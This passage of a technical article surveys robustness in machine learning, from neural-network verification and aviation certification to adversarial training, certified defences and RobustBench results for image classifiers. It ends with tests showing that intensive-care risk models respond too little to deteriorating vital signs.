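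Such differences affected the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples changed the decision on one machine but not on another. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth, the number of incorrect answers attributed to CORA rose from 2 to 20, and those attributed to another tool, NNV, rose from 0 to 19. In 2026 the organisers stopped using near misses as evidence against another tool's proof, though a tool that reported one still got full points.

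*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) takes a more direct approach by checking the program code that implements the network. It provides 912 test programs with known correct answers, from single functions to whole networks, so developers can check whether a code verifier is reliable. If a verifier assumes exact arithmetic, developers can take the practical precaution of proving that the winning score leads by more than the largest possible rounding error.

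### The position of European regulators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first usable guidance on machine learning in April 2021 (Aviation Today, 2021). It covered Level 1 applications, in which software assists a person, so it would not cover a network that turned an unmanned aircraft by itself. EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops visual systems for aircraft, then used a traffic detector in a joint report to work through the evidence a developer might provide, from training to checks on the finished model. In 2024 EASA extended its guidance to applications in which people and software work as a team, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

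EASA also published a joint report on formal verification with the avionics maker Collins Aerospace in April 2023. Collins supplied VNN-COMP with networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, and its engineers call checks of correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions. In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 problems involving these networks, so verifiers can already handle some networks of practical interest to the industry.

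Besides proving local stability, developers seeking approval must justify the choice of properties, the range of operating conditions, the training data and the software that runs the network. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* sets out how to organise such evidence for ACAS Xu as an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its support. The paper follows the work of EUROCAE WG-114/SAE G-34, a joint European and American industry group, on a standard for machine learning in aviation. Existing standards don't fit behaviour learned from data because they assume that engineers write the software to a specification.

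## Image classifiers: training for smaller worst-case changes

Verifiers can now answer all the standard questions about the ACAS Xu networks, which take five inputs. A small colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and proofs about an accurate network that classifies such photographs are often infeasible. Developers therefore train the network to overreact less, then attack it to test how well the training worked. Most of the methods come from research on three public collections of labelled photographs: CIFAR-10, with ten classes such as cat and truck; CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes; and ImageNet, with a thousand classes and larger pictures.

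This research began when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network give an image x a label l of their choosing:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) always found a change that was hard to see but made the network misclassify the image. For AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, the typical change was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 255 brightness levels, and the network labelled every altered photograph in the published sample "ostrich". On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.065 fooled a small network on every image, while random noise more than four times as large fooled it on about 4 per cent. A fifth of those altered digits also fooled a second network with a different design,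 so the errors weren't specific to one model. Depth isn't the cause either, since linear classifiers have the same problem, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out.

### Why ordinary training leaves sensitive directions

Ordinary training minimizes average error, so it can leave in place a sensitivity that barely affects the average. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) shows this with a linear model in which the label depends on one strong signal and d other input directions contain only noise. The learner isn't given the direction of the signal, so it builds its weights from training examples, each of which adds some noise to the weights.

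Suppose there is one training example, the signal has a variance of γ = 1,000, and there are d = 20,000 noise directions with a variance of 1 each. The best weights are the example multiplied by γ / (γ² + d), or 0.00098. Their average squared error on new cases is

d / (γ² + d) = 0.02

Always predicting zero would score 1, so this model is accurate. But its weights still contain some of the training example's noise, and this leftover noise has a length of 0.139. The noise in a new case has a length of about 141. Changing the input by 5 per cent of that length in a random direction moves the prediction by about 0.007, while a change of the same size in the direction of the leftover noise moves it by 0.98, about one standard deviation of the label. Averaging 100 training examples would shrink the leftover noise only about tenfold, so low worst-case sensitivity takes much more data than low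 average error.

In this example the sensitive direction doesn't help to predict the labels. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026) considers directions that do, such as scanner artefacts that happen to accompany a disease in a set of chest X-rays. It proves, for a linear model with normally distributed data only, that a model with the lowest possible error must keep some sensitivity to the artefact. The result is unsurprising, because responding to the artefact reduces error on those data, but it means that more data from the same scanners won't remove the fault.

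Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe the result geometrically. They start from random noise and adjust it until a network is more than 90 per cent confident that it shows, say, a cat. They repeat this many times and measure how many independent directions the resulting images vary in, using

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance along direction j. The measure is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 3 if it is spread equally over three. Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class score about 10. The images that an ordinary network confidently accepts score about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, then every photograph of a dog is close to it.

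The figure of 3,060 partly reflects the method, because pure noise already varies in all 3,072 directions and the search stops as soon as the network is confident. Still, a small change to any patch of noise can make a network classify it as a cat, which is a real fault. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attack better, as Salvatore and colleagues had predicted. Even in the most robust networks, the dimension of these regions was far from that of real photographs.

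### Finding the direction for a given image

A developer who wants to know where a particular prediction is fragile can calculate the most sensitive direction. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, use the matrix

F(x) = Σ p_c · g_c · g_cᵀ, summed over the classes c

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c and g_c is the gradient of ln p_c with respect to the image. For a small change δ, the predicted probabilities shift by about ½ δᵀF(x)δ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The leading eigenvector of F is the direction in which a change of given length shifts them most.

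For an X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, F would have about a trillion entries. However, the useful part follows from a matrix with only one row and column per class, so a diagnosis with two outcomes needs two gradients and a two-by-two matrix. In that case

F(x) = p₁ · p₂ · ∇s · ∇sᵀ

where s is the difference between the two classes' scores. The factor p₁p₂ is 0.25 when the network is undecided and 0.0099 when it is 99 per cent sure. F can therefore make a confident prediction look stable even where the score is steep, and a larger perturbation might still overturn it. A tester should look at the gradient of s as well.

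Sengupta and Anastasio tested the method on retinal scans, chest X-rays and simulated brain images. They replaced 1 to 3 per cent of the pixels with noise, choosing either the most or the least sensitive pixels as ranked by F. The gap in damage between the two choices was larger than with any of the six other methods they tried. Two networks were similarly accurate on enlarged hearts, but one's sensitive region was concentrated near the edge of the heart and the other's was more diffuse. The clinical test sets had only 70 or 100 images per class, and the researchers didn't try to repair anything. The method is best for comparing models or for finding signs that a network relies on something irrelevant, which a radiologist would then have to confirm.

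### Adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed altered digits into their training data, which reduced ordinary test errors from 1.6 per cent to below 1.2 per cent, but finding the alterations was too slow for large networks. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the idea practical and stated it as a min-max problem:

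minimise over θ the average of [ the largest L(f(x + δ; θ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss, y is the true label, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The inner search finds the permitted change to each training image that increases the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images.

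*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) follows what is now common practice on CIFAR-10. The budget ε is 8/255, or eight brightness levels. For each image in a batch, the program starts from a small random change and runs projected gradient ascent, the same search the particle physicists used. Each step moves each pixel by 2/255. After ten steps, the program updates the model's weights using the altered images. The physicists' retraining within measurement error was a simpler version because they made the altered events only once.

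Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training update with ten steps of search takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They also use TRADES, a variant that trains on the original images and penalizes any difference between the model's predictions for the original and altered images. A larger penalty weight makes the predictions more stable but usually less accurate.

Developers have tried to reduce the computation needed to search for worst-case input changes during training. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, sort these attempts into those that reuse calculations between updates, those that take fewer search steps, and those that replace the search with a penalty. Training with a single search step can fail suddenly, because the network learns to resist changes found in one step but remains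 vulnerable to those found by a longer search. A random starting point for the search and a suitable schedule for the size of the weight updates reduce this risk.

### Penalties on the gradient or the Jacobian

For a small enough change, the loss is nearly a straight line, so the worst change within the budget raises it by about

ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

where ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes for all the pixel values. If each of the 3,072 slopes is 0.02, the sum is about 61, and a budget of 8/255 can raise the loss by 1.9. That would take a network from 90 per cent confidence in the right label to 13 per cent. A developer can therefore skip the search and train on

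L(f(x), y) + λ · ‖∇ₓL‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each update now involves differentiating a gradient, which is slower than ordinary training but usually faster than a ten-step search.

The Jacobian J is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. Penalising the sum of its squared entries, ‖J‖², reduces the sensitivity of all the outputs, whatever the true label. There is a shortcut for this too. If δ is random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, then

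average of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ≈ σ² · ‖J‖²

so the developer can run the network on a clean and a noisy copy of the image and penalise the difference. Rajput proves that this works only if the noise has the same strength in every direction and no correlation between directions.

Both penalties measure the slope only at the training image, so they can be low even when the network is steep a short distance away. A decision tree similarly has a gradient of zero right up to its threshold. Later versions also penalise curvature, or any departure from a straight line within the budget.

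A small Jacobian can mislead in another way. Rajput trained a small transformer on CIFAR-10 and compared ordinary training, adversarial training and a noise penalty on the network's internal representation of the image. Adversarial training cut the size of that representation's Jacobian from 34.6 to 3.0, but the average distance between images of the same class, divided by the distance between the centres of different classes, rose from 1.09 to 1.35. With the noise penalty, the Jacobian was 8.1 and the ratio 0.90. This Jacobian depends on the scale of the representation, so halving all the internal values halves it without making any decision more stable, while the ratio stays the same. However, the ratio only measures how well the classes are separated on clean images, so it can't replace testing with an attack. The ordinarily trained network was also only 70 per cent accurate, well below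 what is achievable on CIFAR-10.

Johnson and Rim's own penalty needs no gradient with respect to the image. A network of ReLUs is linear as long as the same units stay active, so they calculate the network's most sensitive directions from its weights and the pattern of active units, then penalise its response along them. On handwritten digits, removing these directions from an attack cut its success rate from 28 to 9 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25 per cent. Adversarial training with 40 search steps took 8.7 times as much computation as training with this penalty. However, the penalty matched the robustness of adversarial training only for changes of up to 1.2 per cent of the image's length, and Johnson and Rim haven't tried it on photographs.

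### Layers with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Constraining a network's layers can guarantee that it is smooth, whereas a penalty only encourages smoothness. If each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor, the whole network can stretch it by at most the product of those factors. Developers enforce each layer's limit by rescaling its weights during training or by using layers that preserve length exactly.

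The bound gives a certificate for each prediction. Suppose the network's Lipschitz constant is at most K and its best score leads the next by m. A change of length r can alter the difference between two scores by at most √2 · K · r, so the label can't change while

r < m / (√2 · K)

With K = 1 and a lead of 0.5, no input change shorter than 0.35 can alter the label. Checking this takes one run of the network and no search.

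However, the product can be much larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a factor of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave the values unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Johnson and Rim argue that constraining every layer therefore restricts a network more than robustness requires, which limits what it can learn.

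### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that gives a guarantee without constraining the layers. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Developers usually train the classifier on noisy images first, because otherwise it labels the copies badly.

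If the top label has a probability of at least p under the noise, no change to the image shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case. Among all classifiers that give the label to 90 per cent of the noisy copies, the label's share falls most when the classifier gives the label to everything on one side of a flat boundary and the image moves a distance r straight towards that boundary. The boundary starts 1.28 standard deviations from the image. After the move it is 1.28 − r/σ standard deviations away, so the label's share is Φ(1.28 − r/σ). A move of 0.3 leaves 75 per cent, and a move of 0.64 leaves half. With any other classifier, the share is at least as large.

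No one can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence limit, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. If all of 100 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which gives a radius of 0.75 for σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is 1.9, but certifying the image takes 100,000 runs of the network. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet test images as correctly labelled at a radius of 0.5.

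These radii measure the length of the whole change, so they aren't comparable with a limit on each pixel. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change of length 1.74. A radius of 0.64 covers uniform changes of only about 3/255 on the CIFAR-10 image, and less than half a brightness level on an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values. Smoothing suits threats that alter a few pixels substantially or many pixels very slightly.

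### What the best models achieve

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, applies the same test to all its entries. It reports each model's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. It also reports robust accuracy, the share the model still labels correctly under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The table gives some CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8/255.

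| Training method | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Curvature penalty | 2019 | 83.11% | 38.50% |
| Local-linearity penalty | 2019 | 86.28% | 52.84% |
| Training for provable bounds | 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial training with synthetic images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

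The networks differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each method. The model in the last row still had the best CIFAR-10 result in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranked it first in June. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it to sort small pictures into ten classes, using 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By their estimation method, that is about a fortieth of the computation used to train Llama 7B, a general-purpose language model.

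*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best entry on ImageNet in July 2026, with a budget of 4/255, had a clean accuracy of 78.80 per cent and a robust accuracy of 62.12 per cent. The entry combines adversarial training with MeanSparse, a component that developers add to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal values. The robust accuracy is probably too high, because stronger attacks have lowered the scores of other networks with this component.

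More computation alone won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million images and fitted the loss with

A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E remains. They predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90 per cent, and that reaching this would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. An extrapolation over nine powers of ten is fragile, but the estimate would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to make brute force practical.

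### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Robustness papers seldom report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel collected that figure for 184 of the 186 robust models on four RobustBench lists, though for 94 of them he had to use a related network. On the lists that limit the change to each pixel, robust models with an exact match were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate than their ordinary counterparts on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The ordinary figures come from other people's training runs, so these differences don't perfectly isolate the effect of robust training. Newer models have narrowed the gap. In 2019 the average robust ImageNet model was 25 points less accurate than the best ordinary model of the time, compared with about 14 points in 2024.

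Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. They imagine data with two classes, +1 and −1. One input matches the class 95 per cent of the time, and only a large change can flip it. Many other inputs are each weakly related to the class. If there are 10,000 of them, each averaging 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other with a standard deviation of 1, their mean identifies the class 99.9 per cent of the time. But an adversary who can change every input by 0.06 can make the weak inputs of one class look exactly like those of the other, and a rule based on their mean is then almost always wrong. A rule that uses only the strong input is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack.

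They prove that no classifier can avoid this conflict on these data. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − d, its accuracy under attack is at most d × 0.95/0.05. A classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy can therefore be at most 19 per cent accurate under attack.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real photographs aren't like this. They measured the distance between images of different classes and found that even the closest pair in CIFAR-10 differs by about 0.21 in some pixel value, nearly seven times the change usually allowed. A rule that gave each image the label of the nearest class would classify them all correctly, and no allowed change could alter its answer. They conclude that the accuracy loss comes from current training methods.

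The two results are compatible because only one concerns data whose classes overlap once the adversary has acted. Yang's group has the better case about what is possible for the photographs they measured. But applying the rule they describe requires knowing where all the images of each class lie, including those no one has photographed. Labelling a new CIFAR-10 picture by its nearest training picture works badly. The existence of a perfect rule doesn't show that a network could learn it from a realistic amount of data.

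Later evidence also suggests that the usual budget is too large for some images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 pictures altered within 8/255 to fool their best model. In a small study, they estimated that about 10 per cent of attacked images no longer fit their original label. Measuring the distances between real photographs had not revealed this, because the altered pictures lie between them. A model that agrees with people on those images is marked wrong, so its robust accuracy could reach only about 90 per cent. This doesn't explain why the best model reaches only 74 per cent.

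Overall accuracy also doesn't show which images robust training helps with. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same networks on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures. When training allowed only small changes to the images, 8 to 12 per cent of the pictures were classified correctly only by the ordinary version, and 4 to 5 per cent only by the robust version. At the usual limit of 4/255, the figures for one network were 15.9 and 3.6 per cent. The researchers attribute the robust version's successes to fine detail that misleads the ordinary one. Filtering out this detail corrected the ordinary version on 32 per cent of the pictures that only the robust version had classified correctly.

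That explanation is plausible for some pictures, but others are probably borderline cases. By definition, the ordinary network was wrong about every picture in the group, so almost any alteration would correct a few. Trimming 2 per cent from the edges removed a third of the pictures from the group and brought in about as many new ones, as we would expect if many predictions were close to changing anyway. Applying the same filter to other pictures that the ordinary network got wrong would help distinguish the two explanations.

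### Models that ignore changes they should notice

Altered pictures that no longer fit their labels also cause problems in training. Adversarial training trains the network to keep the label "horse" for every permitted change, even when people would no longer see a horse. Suppose the true label changes when some quantity reaches 0.50, and a training image has a value of 0.45. With a budget of 0.10, the network has to keep the old label up to 0.55. A network that fully meets this requirement will be wrong between 0.50 and 0.55.

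Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits. They altered images, within the budget, so that human judges saw a different digit. Models trained to resist small perturbations often kept the original label, and some came with a valid proof that they would, even though that label was now wrong.

A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a budget smaller than any change that could alter the true label, and by using different budgets for different classes when some are easier to confuse. The developer can also keep a set of edited images whose correct label has changed, and check that the repaired model changes its answer on them. Robust accuracy can't reveal this fault, because it counts every unchanged answer as a success.

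### Testing with a different attack

Testing with an attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find errors that the first one missed. The limit is least trustworthy when the developer tests with the same attack used in training, because the network may have learned to resist that attack while still misclassifying other images close to the original.

This can happen when the defence hides the gradient. Suppose a developer rounds each pixel to a few brightness levels before the network sees it. The output is then flat almost everywhere, so a gradient search has no direction to follow. The model appears stable, even though a change that crosses a rounding threshold can still alter the label. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven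 relied on effects of this kind. Their attacks broke six completely and one partly. A typical technique was to run the defended network unchanged but calculate the gradient as if a smooth function replaced the rounding step.

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list includes several later defences that failed. One keeps only the most active units in each layer, which makes the output jump as the image changes. Its robust accuracy was 18.5 per cent under AutoAttack and 7.4 per cent after repeated attacks from new starting points. An attack designed for this defence reduced robust accuracy to 0.16 per cent on a different network that used it. Another method, which trains a network so that its Jacobian resembles a natural image, had a robust accuracy of 0.26 per cent.

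The errors can be subtler when developers add a component to an already robust network. The table's last column gives the lowest robust accuracy that RobustBench has recorded for the network with the component, under attacks adapted to that component.

| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, best CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
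| MeanSparse, smaller CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every row, the component seemed to help under the standard test, but the adapted attack erased the gain. For MeanSparse, the attackers replaced its flat response with a smooth one when calculating gradients. The neural ODE passes the network's internal values through a differential equation designed to settle at stable points. For this defence, they also made altered images for the original network and tried them on the defended one. The best robust accuracy on ImageNet would be about 60 per cent if MeanSparse lost as much there as it did on the smaller collections.

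A tester should therefore begin with more steps and more starting points than the developer used in training, and then try an attack that doesn't use gradients. If that attack lowers accuracy more, something is probably hiding the gradients. The tester can also raise the budget to 0.5 per pixel value, which is enough to turn every picture plain grey. No model can then score more than 10 per cent on ten equally common classes, so a higher score means the attack is broken.

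A proof gives a lower limit on a network's robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper limit. For the provably trained network in the first table, the proof covers 32.24 per cent of test images and the network classifies 32.64 per cent correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. The best network has no such proof, so its measured robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent may still fall if someone finds a better attack.

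## Hospital risk models: the danger of responding too little

Robust training can make image classifiers respond too little to changes in their input. This fault is more dangerous in a hospital, where staff use risk models to notice that a patient is getting worse. A model that gave every patient a 7 per cent risk of dying would have zero volatility in the Wells Fargo test, which is the best possible score, but it would never raise an alarm.

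Measures of stability over time have the same weakness. Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, compared models that update a patient's risk as new readings arrive. They wanted to penalise sudden swings without new evidence, which wear out the staff's trust in alarms. Their stability score is the average of

|f(t) − f(t′)| / |t − t′|

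over pairs of times up to ten minutes apart, where f(t) is the predicted risk at time t. Lower is better. For predicting dangerously high potassium in the blood, the best score was 0.0000, from a version of the small language model GPT-2 whose output hardly changed at all over such intervals. But the formula makes no allowance for new information, so a model that reacts at once to an alarming laboratory result scores worse than one that ignores it. AUC doesn't expose the problem either, because it compares patients with one another and not with their own earlier state. For dangerously low blood sugar, the nearly motionless model had the best AUC of the six, at 0.792.

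### Generated patients in intensive care

The main study of undersensitivity in hospital models is *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, by Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025). They tested models that use 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The first data set, from the MIMIC-III database, has 21,139 records, 13.2 per cent of them from patients who died. The second, eICU, has 30,681 records from many hospitals, 11.5 per cent of them from patients who died. Each record covers 17 measurements, such as blood pressure and temperature.

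The researchers tested three models most thoroughly. The first is a logistic regression on 714 summaries of the record, such as the lowest value of a measurement in the last quarter of the period. The second is an LSTM, a neural network that processes the hours in order and carries information forward. The third, a channel-wise LSTM, processes the measurements separately before combining them. The researchers also tested tree ensembles, a transformer, and models of five-year survival for 248,751 breast cancer patients and 205,555 lung cancer patients.

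An ordinary test set contains few patients with extreme readings, so Pias and colleagues generated their own. They started from five real patients who had survived with healthy readings. For each patient, they replaced the 48 hourly values of one vital sign with values scattered around a new level and left everything else unchanged. They repeated this at every level seen in the data, in steps of one unit. They also generated cases by changing two or six vital signs together. These methods produced nearly all of the 177,507 generated patients. If a vital sign stayed in a critical range, they labelled the case a death, and a model passed that case if its predicted risk exceeded its alarm threshold.

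They made the last 12 cases by gradient ascent on the LSTM's error, starting from three other healthy survivors. In these, one or three vital signs get steadily worse. The table shows how many cases each model detected.

| Generated patients | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign in a critical range | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs in critical ranges | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
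| One vital sign getting worse | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Three vital signs getting worse | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The abstract reports that the mortality models missed 66 per cent of the injuries, but the results vary too much between tests for a single average to be very informative.

The channel-wise LSTM barely reacted to single vital signs. Very fast breathing raised its predicted risk to only 0.05 on average, and a body temperature below 34 °C raised it to between 0.01 and 0.08, all well below the threshold of 0.22. This model would probably appear very stable in a test with small random perturbations.

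The logistic regression has a different fault. Its prediction changes smoothly but can only rise or only fall as a reading increases, while most vital signs are dangerous when either too high or too low. When all six vital signs were critically high, the model gave every generated patient a lower risk than the healthy patient on which that case was based. Thirteen of the 17 measurements, including temperature, had negative weights, so high readings lowered the predicted risk.

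### A directional test for one vital sign

A directional test checks whether the output moves the right way. The tester states in advance how the risk should respond when a vital sign worsens, changes that sign step by step, and compares the resulting curve with the statement. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It needs no true outcome for the altered patient, only an expected relation between two predictions. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, write the relation for a harmful change φ as

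f(φ(x)) ≥ f(x) − ε

where ε is a tolerance, which they set at 0.01. They propose 12 relations for intensive care, most of them taken from clinical guidelines. For example, a fall of 5 percentage points in oxygen saturation should not lower the predicted risk that the patient will deteriorate. Two of the relations require the output to stay nearly the same, such as when the tester changes only the patient's recorded race. Wu and colleagues also plan to have doctors review each relation and to drop or revise any that fewer than 80 per cent support.

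A model whose risk score never changes satisfies the relation, so the tester must also require a minimum rise in the score when the patient is clearly in danger, and must know how much of a change could be measurement error.

There is good evidence on the size of the error in measuring breathing rate. Latten, Spek and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy and interobserver-agreement of respiratory rate measurements by healthcare professionals*, showed 448 nurses, doctors and students five videos of a man breathing at a known rate. The participants' counts were within 4 breaths a minute of the true rate 78.2 per cent of the time. A common method is to count for 15 seconds and multiply by four, so missing one breath produces an error of 4 breaths a minute.

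Take a patient who breathes 16 times a minute. An error of 4 either way gives a reading between 12 and 20. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a points system for spotting patients in danger, gives no points anywhere in this range, so the predicted risk should hardly move. NEWS gives its maximum of 3 points at 8 breaths or fewer and at 25 or more, so the risk should be clearly higher there. A tester might write down these rules before running the model:

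- From 12 to 20 breaths, the risk stays within 0.02 of its value at 16.
- At 8 and at 28 breaths, the risk is at least 0.05 above its value at 16.
- From 20 upwards and from 12 downwards, no step lowers the risk by more than 0.01.

The table applies them to four invented models.

| Breaths per minute | NEWS points | Flat model | Jumpy model | One-sided model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
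| 8 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 28 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The jumpy model fails within the range of measurement error, where a miscount of 4 breaths moves the risk by up to 0.07. The flat model fails at both ends, and the one-sided model fails at 8 breaths. Only the sound model passes. But if the tester ranked the models by their total change from row to row, with the smallest total best, the flat model (0.01) and the one-sided model (0.13) would both rank above the sound model (0.17), and the jumpy model (0.42) would come last.

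A single Lipschitz limit for the whole range would not work either. If the predicted risk may change by at most 0.02 over 4 breaths, the slope can be at most 0.005 per breath. That limit would allow a rise of only 0.06 between 16 and 28 breaths, but the sound model's predicted risk rises by 0.11. For this reason, Pias and colleagues warn that training a clinical model for a low Lipschitz constant may make it even less responsive. The limit should apply only where the readings differ by no more than the measurement error and the patient is not in danger.

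The two zones can overlap. For a true rate of 22 breaths a minute, an error of 4 gives a reading between 18 and 26, which spans scores from 0 to 3 NEWS points. In the video with that rate, 10 per cent of the counts would have scored 0 and 24 per cent would have scored 3. No model can ignore the error in this range and still respond to the illness. At best, its output can rise gradually. Counting for a full minute is a better fix because a missed breath then causes an error of only 1, but only 8 per cent of the participants usually did so.

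In time-series models, duration also helps to separate error from illness, because a miscount affects one reading while a patient in trouble usually has many bad readings in a row. A tester can therefore change one hour's value by 4 and expect almost no response, then raise all the values from the last 12 hours and expect a clear response.

### How far ordinary errors change clinical scores

Latten and colleagues also calculated how often the miscounts would change four standard scores. NEWS would change in 18.2 per cent of cases and a related, older score, the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), in 37.1 per cent. Two sepsis screening rules, which use only a single cut-off for breathing rate, would change in about 9 per cent. MEWS changes most often because its point boundaries lie close to some of the tested rates, which shows that a score doctors designed by hand can be oversensitive too.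 MEWS gives a point from 15 breaths a minute, so 36 per cent of the people who watched a man breathing 13 times a minute would have given him one.

The errors may be larger at a real bedside, since the man in the videos was healthy and breathed evenly. They also depend on the instrument. *Clinical validation of video-based vital sign monitoring in the intensive care unit* compared a camera system with reference devices and found that 95 per cent of its errors in breathing rate should lie between about −15 and +11 breaths a minute. For heart rate, the range was −34 to +38 beats a minute, with the larger errors mostly at high heart rates. If a hospital switched to such a system, a perturbation test would have to cover larger input changes, and the number of false alarms might rise too.

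Similar tests of machine-learned hospital models, in which the input errors are as large as those measured in practice, seem to be rare. For blood tests, a hospital could estimate the size of these errors from its laboratory's quality checks, in which staff measure the same sample repeatedly.

### Why the models respond too little

Pias and colleagues suggest several causes but didn't isolate any of them by experiment. Deaths are a small minority in the intensive-care data, so a model can reduce its average error by fitting survivors well. Most readings lie near the middle of their range, which leaves few examples of the critical zones. Patients who died also had fairly similar readings to those who survived on any single vital sign.

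Treatment may also help explain why a model responds too little to a bad reading. Staff act on bad readings, so the records show what happens to patients who have them and are treated. Staff may also set the breathing rate of patients on ventilators, so a slow rate in the records need not mean danger. A model that is accurate for such patients can still be inaccurate for someone whose slow breathing no one has noticed.

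The researchers tried three ways to give deaths more influence in training. SMOTE adds artificial deaths by blending the records of similar patients who died, AdaSyn does the same but adds more where patients who died are hard to distinguish from survivors, and reweighting makes each real death count for more. None of them helped much. The LSTM trained with SMOTE still gave low risks to patients with critically fast breathing or high temperature. AdaSyn improved the response to high blood pressure but did poorly on the other tests. The weak results for SMOTE and AdaSyn are unsurprising, because blending existing records can't produce readings more extreme than those already in them. Reweighting improved the response to low blood pressure in the eICU model but worsened it in the MIMIC-III model.

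A transformer did better, in that its predicted risk rose for both high and low systolic blood pressure, as it should, but it still missed very slow breathing and high fever. Its predictions also fluctuated widely on the eICU tests, so it may have been less undersensitive than the other models but more oversensitive.

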